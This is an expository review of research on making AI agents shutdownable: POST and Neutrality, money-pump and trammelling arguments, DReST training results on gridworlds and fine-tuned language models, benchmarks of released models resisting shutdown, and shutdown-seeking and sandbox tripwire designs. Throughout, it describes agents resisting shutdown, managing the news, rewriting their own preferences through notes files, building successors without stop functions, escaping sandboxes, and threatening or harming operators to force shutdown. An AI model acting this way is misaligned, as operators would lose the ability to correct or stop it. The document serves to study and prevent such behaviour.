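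Petersen turns this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable to it and rules out any that was worse, at an earlier step, than another of these plans. It may then pick any plan that remains. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences who follow the rule are both opportunistic and unexploitable, for example when they predict their own later choices and plan backwards from them. Planning backwards isn't enough without the rule. Petersen is responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that preferential gaps lead agents to play strategies that are worse by their own standards.

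Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. He holds that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on what it can still reach. For example, two paperclip agents might each hold the short trajectory, but one gave up 101 paperclips for it and the other had it from the start. Both can now keep it or take the 100. Their options and preferences are the same, so on Gustafsson's view, if the second agent may take the 100, the first may too. He also rejects resolute choice, in which an agent carries out an earlier plan even if it would now prefer to do something else.

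Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether an agent can follow such a policy, not whether the policy is rational. This answers the charge of irrationality well. To follow the policy, an agent needs a record of past offers and a way to compare them with new ones. Training that penalises bad trades would encourage the agent to follow it. The agent might still find Gustafsson's argument persuasive, but if it already avoids the bad trades, it would gain nothing by completing its preferences.

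Completing its preferences could also make the agent worse off by its present standards. Suppose the neutral paperclip agent considers turning itself into an ordinary maximiser shortly before it must allow or resist shutdown. The maximiser would resist, which yields one paperclip fewer at each trajectory length than allowing shutdown. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to reject the change, even if making it takes no resources. A neutral agent may hire a maximiser as a helper that has a separate shutdown button, but this case concerns the agent's own shutdown.

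After deployment, a neutral+ agent shouldn't face this money pump, since the gaps in its preferences should show only in training. A merely neutral agent can still end up with a worse option than it started with. It might swap $1 at each of two lengths for an investment that pays nothing at the shorter length and $3 at the longer, and then swap that investment for 90 cents at each length. A neutral+ agent that gives both lengths equal weight scores these options at 2, 3 and 1.8, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second.

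### Trammelling

Over a long series of choices, the policy of remembering past options might lead an agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. Forum discussions call this "trammelling". For example, once the paperclip agent has given up the 101 paperclips, it will refuse the 100 every time, as if it preferred the short trajectory. The more options it has turned down, the more often the policy rules out an option it could otherwise choose.

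Petersen's answer depends on what the agent foresees. If the agent knows which choices it may face, it picks a whole plan at the start, and several plans may be acceptable. Carrying one out doesn't show that the agent preferred it. Petersen and Eric Chen give the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, you can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off in the other direction.

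Trammelling can occur if the agent doesn't foresee its later choices, as when the paperclip agent thinks that the first swap is final. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the unforeseen choices involve only outcomes that the agent already knew about. If new outcomes appear, trammelling can occur but is limited. If the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, the agent can still choose between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Under POST, each trajectory-length can form a class, so with ten lengths the agent can still choose freely between the best trajectories of each length. Petersen's formal results don't cover cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events.

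In the discussion under Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. An agent might pick at random between a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button and one in which nobody does, then stop its operators from changing the outcome. For shutdown, what matters is what the agent does, not which plans it once found acceptable. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to keep an agent from interfering, and relied on Thornley's other conditions for that. One of them, Neutrality, rules out giving up paperclips merely to stop the operators from changing the outcome.

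Wentworth then asked whether an agent's observable choices would still show a gap between shutting down and carrying on. He modeled the agent as two subagents, one concerned with what happens if the button is pressed and the other with what happens if it isn't. The subagents might agree that the agent should try to get the button pressed when that would lead to a good outcome, and prevent a press when carrying on would. Petersen doubted that the agent itself, as opposed to its subagents, would prefer this commitment to what it would have done anyway.

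An example suggests that Wentworth found a real problem. Suppose a coin toss affects how many paperclips the agent makes, and early shutdown is equally likely after heads and tails.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips after heads | 10 | 4 |
| Paperclips after tails | 2 | 8 |
| Average without a commitment | 6 | 6 |
| Average if the agent commits to early shutdown after heads and late shutdown after tails | 10 | 8 |

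The commitment is better at both lengths, so a neutral agent will make it if it gives up nothing by doing so. Petersen's rule doesn't prevent this, because an agent that passes up no improvement will include this one in its plan. But the agent is managing the news, and its incentive to do so doesn't depend on closing any preferential gaps. A neutral+ agent has no gaps left to close in the choices it faces after deployment, and it still won't give anything up merely to run longer. Complete preferences are dangerous only if they make the agent care how likely each trajectory-length is.

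### A preference that a coin toss reverses

Neutral agents also violate another of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Independence. Suppose an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y. Independence requires it to keep that preference when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery, Z. Thornley shows that neutral agents don't always do so, using an agent that earns money for its user:

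- **X:** a 0.8 chance of $1 in a trajectory of length 1, and a 0.2 chance of $6 in a trajectory of length 2.
- **Y:** a 0.2 chance of $1 in a trajectory of length 1, and a 0.8 chance of $5 in a trajectory of length 2.
- **Z:** $1 in a trajectory of length 2, for certain.

We can think of choosing X as allowing shutdown and choosing Y as resisting it, since an agent that chooses Y gives up a dollar in the longer trajectory to make that trajectory more likely. Now suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent gets Z or one of the other two.

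| | X | Y | X on heads, Z on tails | Y on heads, Z on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars given length 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dollars given length 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Probability of length 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In a direct choice, the agent prefers X to Y because X is as good as Y given length 1 and better given length 2. Before the toss, however, it prefers the mixture with Y. This is because tails always leads to a long trajectory worth only $1, and such trajectories make up five-sixths of the long trajectories in the mixture with X but only five-ninths in the mixture with Y.

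So before the toss the agent wants to choose Y if the coin lands heads, but once it has seen heads it wants X. This opens it to another money pump. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it Y on heads and Z on tails, and it knows that someone will offer to swap Y for X after heads. It expects to accept, which makes the ticket worth less to it now. A neutral+ agent with equal weights would pay up to about 47 cents at each length to have the swap blocked, even though it could get the same result for free by turning down the swap.

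The policy that stopped the paperclip agent from trading down doesn't help here. Petersen's rule applies only when the agent's preferences don't settle the choice, and after heads the agent strictly prefers X. His proofs for uncertain choices also don't cover this agent, because they assume preferences that satisfy Independence. In those proofs, an agent has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree on which has the higher expected utility.

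A resolute agent would escape both money pumps, but only by carrying out its original plan and choosing Y, which here means resisting shutdown. An agent with the narrower policy of refusing options worse than those it has already turned down would avoid the first pump and allow shutdown after heads. But before the toss, it would still have a reason to change itself to prefer Y to X. Thornley acknowledges that an agent changed in this way would resist shutdown whenever resisting gave it Y and allowing shutdown gave it X.

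### How hard it is for an agent to change itself

Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and costly, and notes that people can make them more difficult and more expensive. Difficulty is the better safeguard, because the cost an agent will accept rises with the stakes. If the second timestep in X and Y were worth *R* dollars instead of $5, a neutral+ agent with equal weights would pay up to about 0.14*R* − 0.22 dollars at each length for the change, or about $139 for a prize of $1,000. It might accept a much higher cost if the change could help it in every similar gamble it meets later, whereas a robot built to resist shutdown after one coin toss is useful only once. Keeping the agent away from its own parameters and training code makes the change difficult in a way that doesn't depend on the stakes like this.

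But an agent may be able to change its preferences without altering its parameters. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so anything that makes the agent reliably choose Y over X has changed its preferences. If an agent reads its own notes at the start of each task, a standing instruction in those notes might be enough to do this. Developers would have to control what the agent can write to its later self as well as its access to training.

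As with managing the news, Thornley expects a neutral agent to act openly. This is more convincing if the agent would change its preferences through a training run than if it would do so by adding a line to a file of notes. The expectation also holds only until the change takes effect. The altered agent is willing to give something up to avoid shutdown after good news, so it may be willing to hide what it has done. Its operators therefore need to catch the change as it happens.

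He again expects the agent mainly to make itself shut down after any news except the very best. This change would at least be easy to notice, because an agent that kept shutting itself down would soon fail at its job and its developers would investigate. They might still be too late if the very best news came first.

The agent's present preferences limit what it would want to become. It has no general reason to start valuing a longer life, since an agent that did so would often resist shutdown even when resisting left it with fewer paperclips or dollars at every trajectory-length. It wants a later self that resists only where its present plan calls for resistance, but it may not be able to make such a precise change. An agent that retrained itself to choose Y after heads might end up resisting shutdown after tails as well. That risk gives it a reason for caution only to the extent that it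 expects the mistake to lower its results given some trajectory-length.

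## What training experiments have tested

Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to develop the preferential gaps that Thornley's proposal needs, so he and his collaborators designed a reward to produce them, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). Under DReST, an agent receives less reward for choosing a trajectory-length it has already chosen often. This encourages it to vary the length at random, as an agent with no preference between lengths would.

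### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried DReST in gridworlds, the small grids of coins with a button that delays shutdown. The agent goes through the same gridworld many times. One run is a mini-episode, and a whole series of runs is a meta-episode. In mini-episode number *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

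λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.9.
- N is the number of earlier runs in the series in which the agent chose the same length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the most coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length.

The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing as well as it can at its chosen length, and makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The power of λ depends on the agent's earlier choices. If the agent had divided its runs evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times by now. The power of λ is above 1 for a length chosen less often than this, and below 1 for a length chosen more often.

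The table gives the rewards for three runs with two lengths, if the agent always collects the best coins available.

| Lengths chosen | First run | Second run | Third run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short, short | 1 | 0.949 | 0.9 | 2.849 |
| Short, short, long | 1 | 0.949 | 1.111 | 3.060 |
| Short, long, then either | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 3.054 |

An agent that always chooses the same length earns 2.849, while one that chooses each length with equal probability earns 3.004 on average. The agent would earn more by following certain fixed sequences, but it can't, because every run looks the same to it and it has no memory of earlier runs. Over each 64-run series in the experiment, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 19, while one that chooses with equal probability averages about 67.

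The lack of memory is essential, because an agent that could count its runs would earn about 102 without choosing randomly, by picking the short length 32 times and then the long length 32 times. Designers can easily keep a gridworld agent from counting, but an agent that works on a real computer might work out which run it was in from a date or a leftover file, and DReST would reward it for using that clue.

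Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that any policy with the highest expected return over a series of two or more runs collects the best coins at each length and chooses every length equally often. The formula seems to contradict this for long series. Over 64 runs, an agent that chooses one length 70 per cent of the time has an expected return of about 67.6, compared with 66.9 at even odds, because the rarer length can earn a large bonus late in the series. The theorem therefore appears to need a limit on the length of the series. This matters little because the difference is about 1 per cent and the argument for Neutrality needs only a random choice, not an even one.

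### Scores for usefulness and neutrality

The experiments score agents on two measures. If P(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with length *l*, then:

- usefulness = the sum over lengths of P(l) × (coins the agent expects to collect given l ÷ the most it could expect given l)
- neutrality = − the sum over lengths of P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Coins count for slightly less the later the agent collects them. The neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how random that choice is. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time.

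Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, and either that coin or one worth 4 in a long run. Ignoring the discount for time, it would score as follows:

| Behaviour | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Always long, collecting the 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Long nine times in ten, best coin each time | 1 | 0.47 |
| Each length half the time, best coin each time | 1 | 1 |
| Each length half the time, but only the 2 in long runs | 0.75 | 1 |

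The neutrality score measures how randomly an agent chooses when it knows exactly how long each trajectory will be. The condition called Neutrality is about choices under uncertainty, so an experiment has to measure it separately.

### The first gridworlds

In the main example of the 2024 paper, a run ends after four timesteps unless the agent enters a cell with a button that adds four more. The coins are worth 1, 2 and 3. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. They used a simple form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. Each agent used a table with an entry for each situation instead of a neural network, and completed 131,072 runs.

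The agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and collected the 3. They scored 0.936 for usefulness and 0.199 for neutrality. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the 3 when they pressed it and the 2 when they didn't. They scored 0.900 for usefulness and 0.995 for neutrality. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" is small in this setting. That conclusion covers the training required, but not the loss that Thorstad objects to. Here the DReST agents collect an average of roughly 2.5 per run, compared with about 3 for the others.

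DReST divides each reward by the maximum an agent could earn at its chosen length, which may be unknown for a real task. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried leaving the division out. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of the maximum may be enough. But 0.5 is a loose standard, because an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time still reaches it. Some real tasks will fall outside this range of values. For example, half a bridge is worth much less than a tenth of a finished one. Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering λ in such cases, which strengthens the incentive to vary the length.

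Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their nine gridworlds, so no agent faced a gridworld it hadn't seen. No single agent showed a preferential gap either. An agent with this gap would prefer a long run with 2 coins to a long run with 1, but choose at random between either of these and the same short run. Different agents made these choices, and the researchers expected that one agent trained in all the gridworlds would make them all.

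### Unfamiliar gridworlds and language models

Cullen and colleagues trained single agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others with designs not used in training. The agents were neural networks trained with two widely used algorithms, PPO and A2C. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in training | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
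|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the others in new gridworlds, by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who hypothesize that acting at random keeps an agent from overfitting to its training gridworlds. Even the better agents missed about a quarter of the coins they could have reached.

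Neutrality scores fell in new gridworlds, but they fell less when the training set was more varied. In a shorter experiment, PPO agents trained on only 34 gridworlds scored 0.846 for neutrality in training and 0.524 in new gridworlds. When Cullen and colleagues added reflected, rotated and shifted copies to the training set, the score in new gridworlds rose to 0.805. An agent may therefore choose randomly between lengths in the situations it trained on but much less randomly elsewhere, so developers would need to train it in a wide range of situations.

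Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) language models. They began with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and gave it written descriptions of gridworlds with five possible courses of action. On 1,000 test prompts with larger coin values than any in training, the DReST version chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option the other 564 times. A version trained with an ordinary reward always chose the best long option. The DReST version's neutrality score averaged 0.966 over prompts with many different pairs of coin values, so changing the coin values did not give it a firm preference. This suggests a preferential gap rather than indifference.

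A revised version of the experiment used Qwen3-8B and a larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and replaced the coins with office work. In one prompt, the model must write a policy memo that will score 7 or 6 if it keeps to the shorter run and 10 or 8 if it asks for more time. The 500 test prompts used kinds of task that weren't in the training data. Training lowered the probability Qwen gave to the longer options from 0.995 to 0.487, and lowered Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Llama's neutrality score rose from 0.709 to 0.999, close to Qwen's, and its usefulness score rose from 0.944 to 1.

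These scores are much better than those of the gridworld agents, but the test was easier. The new tasks had the same format as the old ones, with four labelled options, and the prompt stated each option's length and score. The model only had to recognise the best short option and the best long one and divide its probability between them, without writing a memo itself.

### Whether random choice becomes Neutrality

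The revised experiment is the only one of these that tests the step from random choice to Neutrality in any detail. Cullen and colleagues gave both models 500 prompts in which the time of shutdown was uncertain and the model could change the odds at the expense of its work. In one example, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

| | Leave the odds alone | Change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Score given early shutdown | 4 | 3 |
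| Score given late shutdown | 9 | 8 |
| Probability of late shutdown | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Expected score | 6 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximiser changes the odds, while an agent that satisfies Neutrality does not. The training prompts included nothing like this, because every option in them had a definite length.

| Model | Average probability of changing the odds | Share of prompts where that was the likelier choice |
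|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen after training | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama before training | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama after training | 0.227 | 0.000 |

DReST therefore affected more than the choices it rewarded, in the direction Thornley predicted. But Neutrality requires an agent to reliably leave the odds alone, so both columns should be zero. The trained models come close if they always give their most likely answer, because they then almost never change the odds. When Qwen instead samples its answers, as language models often do, it changes the odds about three times in ten. An agent that did so independently at each of ten opportunities would have a 97 per cent chance of changing the odds at least once.

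Control prompts help to show whether the models had learned Neutrality, which requires an agent to change the odds if this improves its score at every length. Qwen favoured changing the odds when this improved its score at every length, was close to evenly split when it made no difference, and weakly favoured leaving them alone when changing them was worse. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when this would have improved its score at every length. It may have learned to avoid interfering with shutdown in general. Operators might well prefer that, but it isn't Neutrality and doesn't support the argument that random choice leads to Neutrality.

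The evidence has two further gaps. In the main test, changing the odds always made late shutdown more likely, so the test doesn't show whether the models would accept a lower score to shut down early. Cullen and colleagues also compared the DReST models only with the same models before fine-tuning, not with versions fine-tuned on the same prompts with an ordinary reward, so some of the change might come from practice at comparing scores within each length rather than from learning to choose lengths at random.

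The first version of the experiment included such a comparison, in a smaller test. The model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, which raised its expected number of coins but lowered the number it would get at each length. The model trained with an ordinary reward did so on 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the DReST model on 47 per cent. An agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it. The 47 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to pick between any two options at random would delay shutdown about 50 per cent of the time.

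### How often released models resist shutdown

Other researchers have measured how models without this training respond when someone tells them to stop. In the most comprehensive study Thorstad found, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) interrupted thirteen leading models partway through a list of maths problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

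Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that clearer instructions removed the resistance entirely in three leading models. Explaining exactly how to comply was enough. So was explaining why people wanted the shutdown, even when the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that models would resist when both the request and its reasons are clear. The results suggest that much of the resistance came from models putting an assigned task ahead of an ambiguous instruction, rather than from a settled aim of staying on.

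More recent non-compliance rates also depend heavily on how the shutdown request arrives. Biyani and colleagues tested models with and without a way to check whether a request really came from their operator. The table shows non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The last column shows how often each model wrongly stopped for an unauthorised request that the researchers placed in a file or query result.

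| Model | Non-compliance with a check | Non-compliance without a check | Wrong stops, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When models had no way to check whether a request was genuine, those that most often obeyed genuine requests also tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. But doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain all non-compliance. In recorded sessions with software developers, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

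These rates are weak evidence for or against DReST. POST concerns when the shutdown signal arrives, and an agent could satisfy it while ignoring the signal. Cullen and colleagues plan to try DReST on Terminal-Bench and other realistic tasks, but their published results come from gridworlds and multiple-choice prompts.

### The old failures remain untested

None of the DReST experiments let an agent bind itself before receiving news, build another agent or modify itself. A gridworld agent can only move up, down, left or right, and nothing in the gridworld happens by chance. Thornley and colleagues propose adding buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time, but leave this to future work. The language models choose once from a list of options, none of which builds another agent or changes the model's later preferences.

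The prompts about uncertain shutdown can't test whether a model manages the news. In the prompt about the mayor's speech, early shutdown always gives one score and late shutdown another, so the timing of shutdown is not evidence about anything else, such as how a coin landed.

Qwen's behaviour on the control prompts is still a warning. The model favoured changing the odds of shutdown when doing so improved its score at each trajectory length. A neutral agent that builds a robot to resist shutdown after good news has the same motive. The control prompts stated the scores, but in Thornley's coin-toss example the agent has to work out for itself that building the robot raises the score it can expect from a long trajectory. A language model might fail to notice this and therefore not build the robot. If so, robot-building might appear only in more capable models.

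A prompt could easily test for the successor problem by offering a model the earlier choice between paperclip machines that obey the shutdown button and slightly more productive ones that ignore it. A neutral model that cared only about paperclips would always choose the machines that ignore the button. More successful DReST training could therefore worsen the result on this test, unless developers had also trained the model to care about what its machines do.

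Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested Neutrality+ either. In their main test on uncertain shutdown, one option is better at every trajectory length, so the model never has to weigh a loss at one length against a gain at another. An agent has to make that trade-off when it considers any investment or decides whether a robot that resists shutdown is worth the cost of building it.

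## Two other designs: agents that seek shutdown and agents that rank shutdown separately

Thornley's agents have no preference about when they shut down. Two other designs give the agent a preference. One makes it want to shut down, and the other makes it want to follow the shutdown command, whether the command is to stop or to carry on. Neither design compensates the agent for shutting down, so the 2015 results about utility indifference don't automatically apply.

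### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. If it could reach its off-switch at once, it would be useless, so its makers put obstacles in the way and remove them once it has done some work. For example, if they worry that the AI will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. The AI then does the tasks unless it has learned to hack, in which case it opens the safe itself and shuts down.

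One claimed benefit is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold, and could reward the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They could use the same goal whatever the AI's job. Goldstein and Robinson accept that training could still go wrong. For instance, an AI that came to value pressing the button might disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related fault, in which an AI values steps towards shutdown for their own sake. If each step is worth 0.1 to the AI and it can repeat steps, it gains 0.1 each time it repeats one instead of shutting down.

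Another claimed benefit is that an AI that wants to shut down can't do anything further once it has succeeded. An AI that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to count them again or make some spares. But an AI that wants to shut down might do a great deal beforehand. Goldstein and Robinson consider one that fears it will get only one attempt, and so disempowers humanity first. They answer that simply trying to shut down would be more reliable, since people might stop an AI that was trying to disempower them. That is plausible if the AI only has to press a button, but less so if it wants to stay off for good, because it then has a reason to make sure that nobody can restart it.

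### A tripwire that the agent wants to set off

Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage of a shutdown-seeking AI may be that it would reveal its dangerous capabilities. Developers normally have to look for such capabilities in an AI that may be hiding them. If a capability gives a shutdown-seeking AI a way to reach its shutdown button, the AI will use it to shut down.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea using two sandboxes, one inside the other. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits what a program can affect. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing the world. If it can't shut down, its secondary goal is to be helpful. Any capability that worries the designers should be enough for the AI to escape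 the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained access to the internet could visit the page, and one that had learned to manipulate people could get someone else to visit it.

Conitzer also sets out conditions under which nobody would ever build a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of capabilities, there must be a weaker set such that:

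- an AI with at least the weaker capabilities can get out of the inner sandbox;
- people build and evaluate an AI that is stronger than this but not yet dangerous before they try anything more powerful;
- that AI immediately gets out and presses the button; and
- people then stop building stronger AI.

The conclusion follows because the AI in between would shut down and people would go no further. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong". The last one seems especially doubtful, because a company whose AI keeps shutting down has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

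### Doing harm in order to be switched off

An agent will try to get its shutdown button pressed if the reward for shutdown is too high (Theorem 2 in the 2015 paper). This fully applies to an agent that values only shutdown. If its operators can reach the button but it can't, frightening them into pressing it may be quicker than doing the work.

In an earlier draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that such manipulation would do no significant harm, because it would only lead to the AI being shut down. The published paper omits this reply. Comments on the draft show why it was weak. An AI might carry out a threat instead of merely making it, because real damage is more likely to get the button pressed.

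The published reply is that designers must build the obstacles well. Suppose an AI meant to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will switch it off. Its makers could give the next version only a "slow shutdown" for doing this, cutting its computing power until it was barely running and could do nothing to speed up its shutdown. The draft also suggested separate buttons for a "happy" shutdown, which the AI would seek, and a "sad" one, which it would avoid.

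Both remedies bring back an old difficulty. Suppose the AI values a quick shutdown at 1, never shutting down at 0, and an emergency shutdown at *s*. If it works, it has a 0.8 chance of finishing and earning a quick shutdown, so working is worth 0.8. If it does harm, there is a 0.95 chance that its operators press the emergency button, so harm is worth 0.95*s*. The AI therefore prefers to work if *s* is below about 0.84. But if *s* is below 0.8, the AI expects more from working than from an emergency shutdown, and has a reason to stop its operators from pressing the button.

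| Chance of finishing the task | The AI does harm if *s* is above | The AI resists the emergency button if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.3 |

The safe range is narrow and shifts whenever the AI's prospects change. A fixed reward for shutdown has the same fault, which utility indifference was designed to remove. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the precise weighting needed for indifference would be hard to train, and that their own design is simpler. But their design also needs a precise weighting once it includes a worse kind of shutdown as punishment for misbehaviour. Operators could use the emergency button only when they had caught the AI misbehaving, and otherwise shut it down quickly, but the AI would then gain from causing harm that they couldn't trace to it.

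Goldstein and Robinson add that a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. This is true if the agent only produces disturbing pictures, but not if it does irreversible harm. They also say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective obstacles are impossible to build. That seems too demanding, since anyone who deploys a capable AI needs a positive reason to think the obstacles will work.

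Even if the AI does no harm, it may keep getting itself switched off. Goldstein and Robinson count this as a safety tax, the kind of loss Thorstad attributes to technical solutions more generally. To avoid it, they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test a development process and then deploying AIs with other goals. They concede that the deployed AIs would have no tripwire. These AIs might also resist shutdown, which is the problem the design was meant to solve.

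### Machines that outlast a shutdown-seeking agent

A shutdown-seeking agent judges an action by the actual probability that it will lead to shutdown, so it has no incentive to manage the news. In the coin example, the agent prefers an arm that always presses the button to one that presses it only after tails.

The successor problem can still arise, partly because this agent also gives no weight to what happens after a press. Suppose the operators promise to shut the agent down once its machines have made 1,000 paperclips. The agent has a 0.90 chance of finishing if the machines have a stop function and a 0.91 chance if they don't, so it leaves the stop function out, no matter how much harm the machines might do later. The operators can respond by refusing to shut the agent down until they have inspected the machines. This is an advantage over the U-agent, which doesn't care whether anyone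 presses its button, but it works only for faults that the inspectors can find.

Goldstein and Robinson address successors in a footnote. They argue that an AI designing a subagent faces much the same problems as people designing an AI. The subagent might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so they expect the AI to want a safe subagent, perhaps one that also seeks shutdown. But the AI needs the subagent to be safe only until the AI itself is shut down, so a subagent that finishes the job and causes a disaster a year later would still serve its purposes. One that causes a disaster immediately might serve them even better, if the operators respond by switching everything off. Conitzer warns that an AI might even create other powerful AIs before shutting down, to make sure that it really does shut down.

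Designers could try to widen the goal to cover the agent's successors. The danger, which Goldstein and Robinson describe in another footnote, is that an AI that thought it was identical with all its copies might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that every part of itself was permanently off. Conitzer's theorem instead treats the ability to create other AIs as a dangerous capability, so the AI should shut down before it acquires that ability. But an agent can write a program with no stop function long before it can break out of a sandbox. If writing such a program counted as a dangerous capability, most programming agents would shut down before doing any useful work.

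The design does better when the agent can modify itself. A shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to keep its goal, because losing it would make shutdown less likely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that, for the same reason, the agent may resist people who try to change its goal.

### A machine that serves preferences it must learn

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both want to satisfy the human's preferences but only the human knows them. The robot estimates them from a record of the human's choices and recommends an action. It can then carry out the action, leave things as they are, or defer to the human, who may allow the action or switch the robot off.

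Suppose the robot thinks its recommendation is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting on the recommendation has an expected value of 0. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 5, since she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she chooses wrongly one time in five, deferring is still worth (0.5 × 8) − (0.5 × 2) = 3. But a robot that is certain its recommendation is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and only 8 from deferring to this human, so it doesn't defer.

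Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the human can make mistakes, the robot will accept her supervision only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 error-prone choices. A robot that used only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred.

Benavoli and colleagues allow the human to have incomplete preferences, so she can report that two options are incomparable. She may care about several things that she can't weigh against each other. If she always had to pick one option, she might pick differently on different occasions, and her choices would look like mistakes. A robot with no uncertainty would then stop deferring to her. These gaps are in the human's preferences about tasks, whereas POST uses preferential gaps to stop an agent from caring when it shuts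 down.

### Blocking and causing a shutdown

To model shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues pair each action with a variable that is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on. The human gives a command, which is also 1 or 0. In this game, the robot's options include BLOCK, which means staying on and carrying out some action, and CAUSE, which means shutting down with some action. They require that:

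- the robot never chooses BLOCK when the human has told it to shut down;
- it never chooses CAUSE when she has told it to stay on; and
- preferences about tasks don't depend on whether the robot shuts down, and preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task.

Under the independence requirement, the robot's utility is the sum of a value for the shutdown variable and a value for the task. Suppose that tasks are worth between 0 and 10. To make the robot always obey a command to shut down, shutting down must be worth over 10 more than staying on, or a good enough task would tempt it to stay on. To make it always obey a command to stay on, staying on must be worth over 10 more than shutting down. No fixed values can do both. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can meet all these requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on the command. Giving it a bonus of 11 for doing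 as it is told would work:

| Command | Value if the robot stays on | Value if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | task + 11 | task |
| Shut down | task | task + 11 |

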